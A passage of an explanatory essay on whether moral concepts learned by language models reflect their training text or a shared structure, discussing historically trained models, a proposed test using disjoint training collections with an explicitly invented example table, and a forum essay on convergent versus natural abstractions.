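Killing people and stealing money had extremely negative scores in every collection. In nineteenth-century books, the scores for different kinds of marriage changed in strength from decade to decade but stayed in the same order.

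The scores that changed between collections are more informative than those that stayed the same. Schramowski and colleagues started each time from an encoder already trained on modern forums, news and Wikipedia, so its consistently low score for killing may be left over from that training. Some collections were also small. The 1987 news has about 107,000 sentences, compared with 231 million in the nineteenth-century books, and some of the scored actions never appear in it. A change between collections may also reflect genre, since journalists and novelists write about marriage for different reasons.

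Models trained from scratch on old text have no leftover modern training. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, including TimeCapsuleLLM (text up to 1875), GPT-1900, its own TypewriterLM (up to 1913) and Talkie-1930. So far, the evidence about the moral content of such models comes from their output. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on pre-1918 text. When prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller model produced a stock antisemitic character from the newspapers of the time. The larger model, given a neutral news opening, wrote an ordinary birth notice. Moral attitudes in the training text can evidently carry over into a model's output, though the antisemitic passage is a single prompted sample.

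*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) collected moral verdicts from Talkie-1930, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. The researchers wanted to test whether people could predict the verdicts, so they kept only answers that were coherent, concise and possible to guess. That selection makes the verdicts unsuitable for measuring how closely Talkie-1930 agrees with modern models. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions more generally that a model of a period's texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them, because the written record is a biased sample of what people did.

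### A test with separate training text

No study appears to have compared moral directions across models trained from scratch on separate bodies of text. Comparing the historical models would be an imperfect test because they range from 107 million to 13 billion parameters, and several were probably trained on the same nineteenth-century books. Modern training collections often include old books too, so historical and modern models may also share text. Comparing a model trained on pre-1918 Polish text with a modern English-only model would reduce the overlap, but the two would also differ in language, period and probably size.

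A cleaner test would start with two collections that have no documents in common. Researchers would remove quotations and near-copies, then train two models of the same design on each collection, from different random starting points. They could then compare models that learned from the same text with models that learned from separate texts, using both moral and concrete words. The results might look like this invented example:

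| Words | Same text | Separate texts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Concrete | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The first column shows the similarity possible when models differ only in their random start. Separate texts lower the score for concrete words by 0.10, which reflects general differences in topic and vocabulary. The further drop of 0.20 for moral words would suggest that their geometry depends especially heavily on the training text. If the scores for both kinds of word fell by 0.10, shared text would matter no more for moral words than for concrete ones.

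How researchers divide the training text determines what the test can show. Splitting one web crawl at random gives two collections that share no pages but contain the same websites, authors and opinions. A match between models trained on them would rule out only the influence of particular documents. If the text is divided by period, language or community, the collections also differ in what people say about right and wrong, so a match would be stronger evidence that shared text does not explain it.

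The test sentences also have to make sense to both models. *Time Machine Experiments* used only moral questions that would have been intelligible before 1930, and a similar rule would work here. Researchers would need to exclude text written by other language models and avoid tuning the models on a common dataset, which complicated the results of Hämmerl and colleagues. Small models might be enough, since the foundation probes in OLMo-2 1B became accurate early in training.

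### Two readings of a match

If moral geometry did match across models trained on separate texts, the result would still have two possible explanations. The models might recover structure in the world that any good learner would find, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes for representations in general. Or they might recover the statistics of human writing, which could be similar across languages and centuries because people wrote all of it.

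*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, distinguishes natural abstractions from convergent ones, which is useful for the first reading. A *natural* abstraction is a summary that the world itself supports, such as the temperature of a gas, and that many kinds of learner would find. A *convergent* abstraction is one that learners reach because they face similar pressures in similar environments. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid also swim fast but have no spine, and they look quite different. The essay argues that agreement between similar learners is evidence of convergence but doesn't show that the abstraction is natural.

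The essay's main example comes from image recognition. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the picture can make a classifier label it a toaster. Classifiers trained on each image at several resolutions make more human-like mistakes, so how closely a classifier's categories match human ones depends on a detail of its design. The author worries that human and AI abstractions of "good" could overlap in the same way, agreeing on ordinary cases but diverging once a capable system optimises hard for its own version. The author does not claim to know whether this is true of current models.

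Most moral datasets consist of clear cases, on which even a shallow match would produce high agreement. Researchers could run a harder test than any so far by searching for texts that one model scores as extremely good and checking whether a second model agrees. If the second model's scores fell as the search went on, the match would be convergent at best.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how far "good" would converge. One argued that human morality is an adaptation to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people, so human cultures might share an idea of good that intelligent social insects would not. Another replied that moral instincts differ from moral concepts, since people understand complete altruism without practising it. Language models could likewise learn the concept from text without having the instinct. A third objected that whether things form a cluster depends on the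 space used to measure them, since colours that are close together in one standard coding can be far apart in another. Two transformers trained in similar ways may build similar spaces, in which case their agreement would partly reflect their design.

The second reading needs fewer assumptions. No labels from Moral Foundations Theory are attached to the training text, yet OLMo models develop distinct directions for the theory's foundations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* attributes this to "distributional statistics alone". Adding more languages or older books gives a model a wider sample of human writing, but that sample still depends on what people chose to record and how they described it. This is partly true of pictures too, because people decide what to photograph.

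The two readings overlap, however, because some patterns in writing have causes outside writing. If every society has to deal with violence and cheating, texts from every society will connect them with blame and punishment. A model that learned only the statistics of those texts would still learn something about social life. The results from the retrained Moral Choice Machine are at least compatible with a mixture, in which condemnation of killing and theft is common to nearly all text while attitudes to marriage or meat vary with the source.

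Comparing more human texts can't fully separate the two explanations, since both predict a match wherever people's concerns are similar. A learner that had never seen human writing could provide better evidence. For example, researchers could train artificial agents to trade and cooperate in a simulated world, then check whether the agents' activations separate cheating from fair exchange and group such situations the way language models group written descriptions of them. Shared text could not explain a match in that case, but the researchers' design of the world and its rewards still could.
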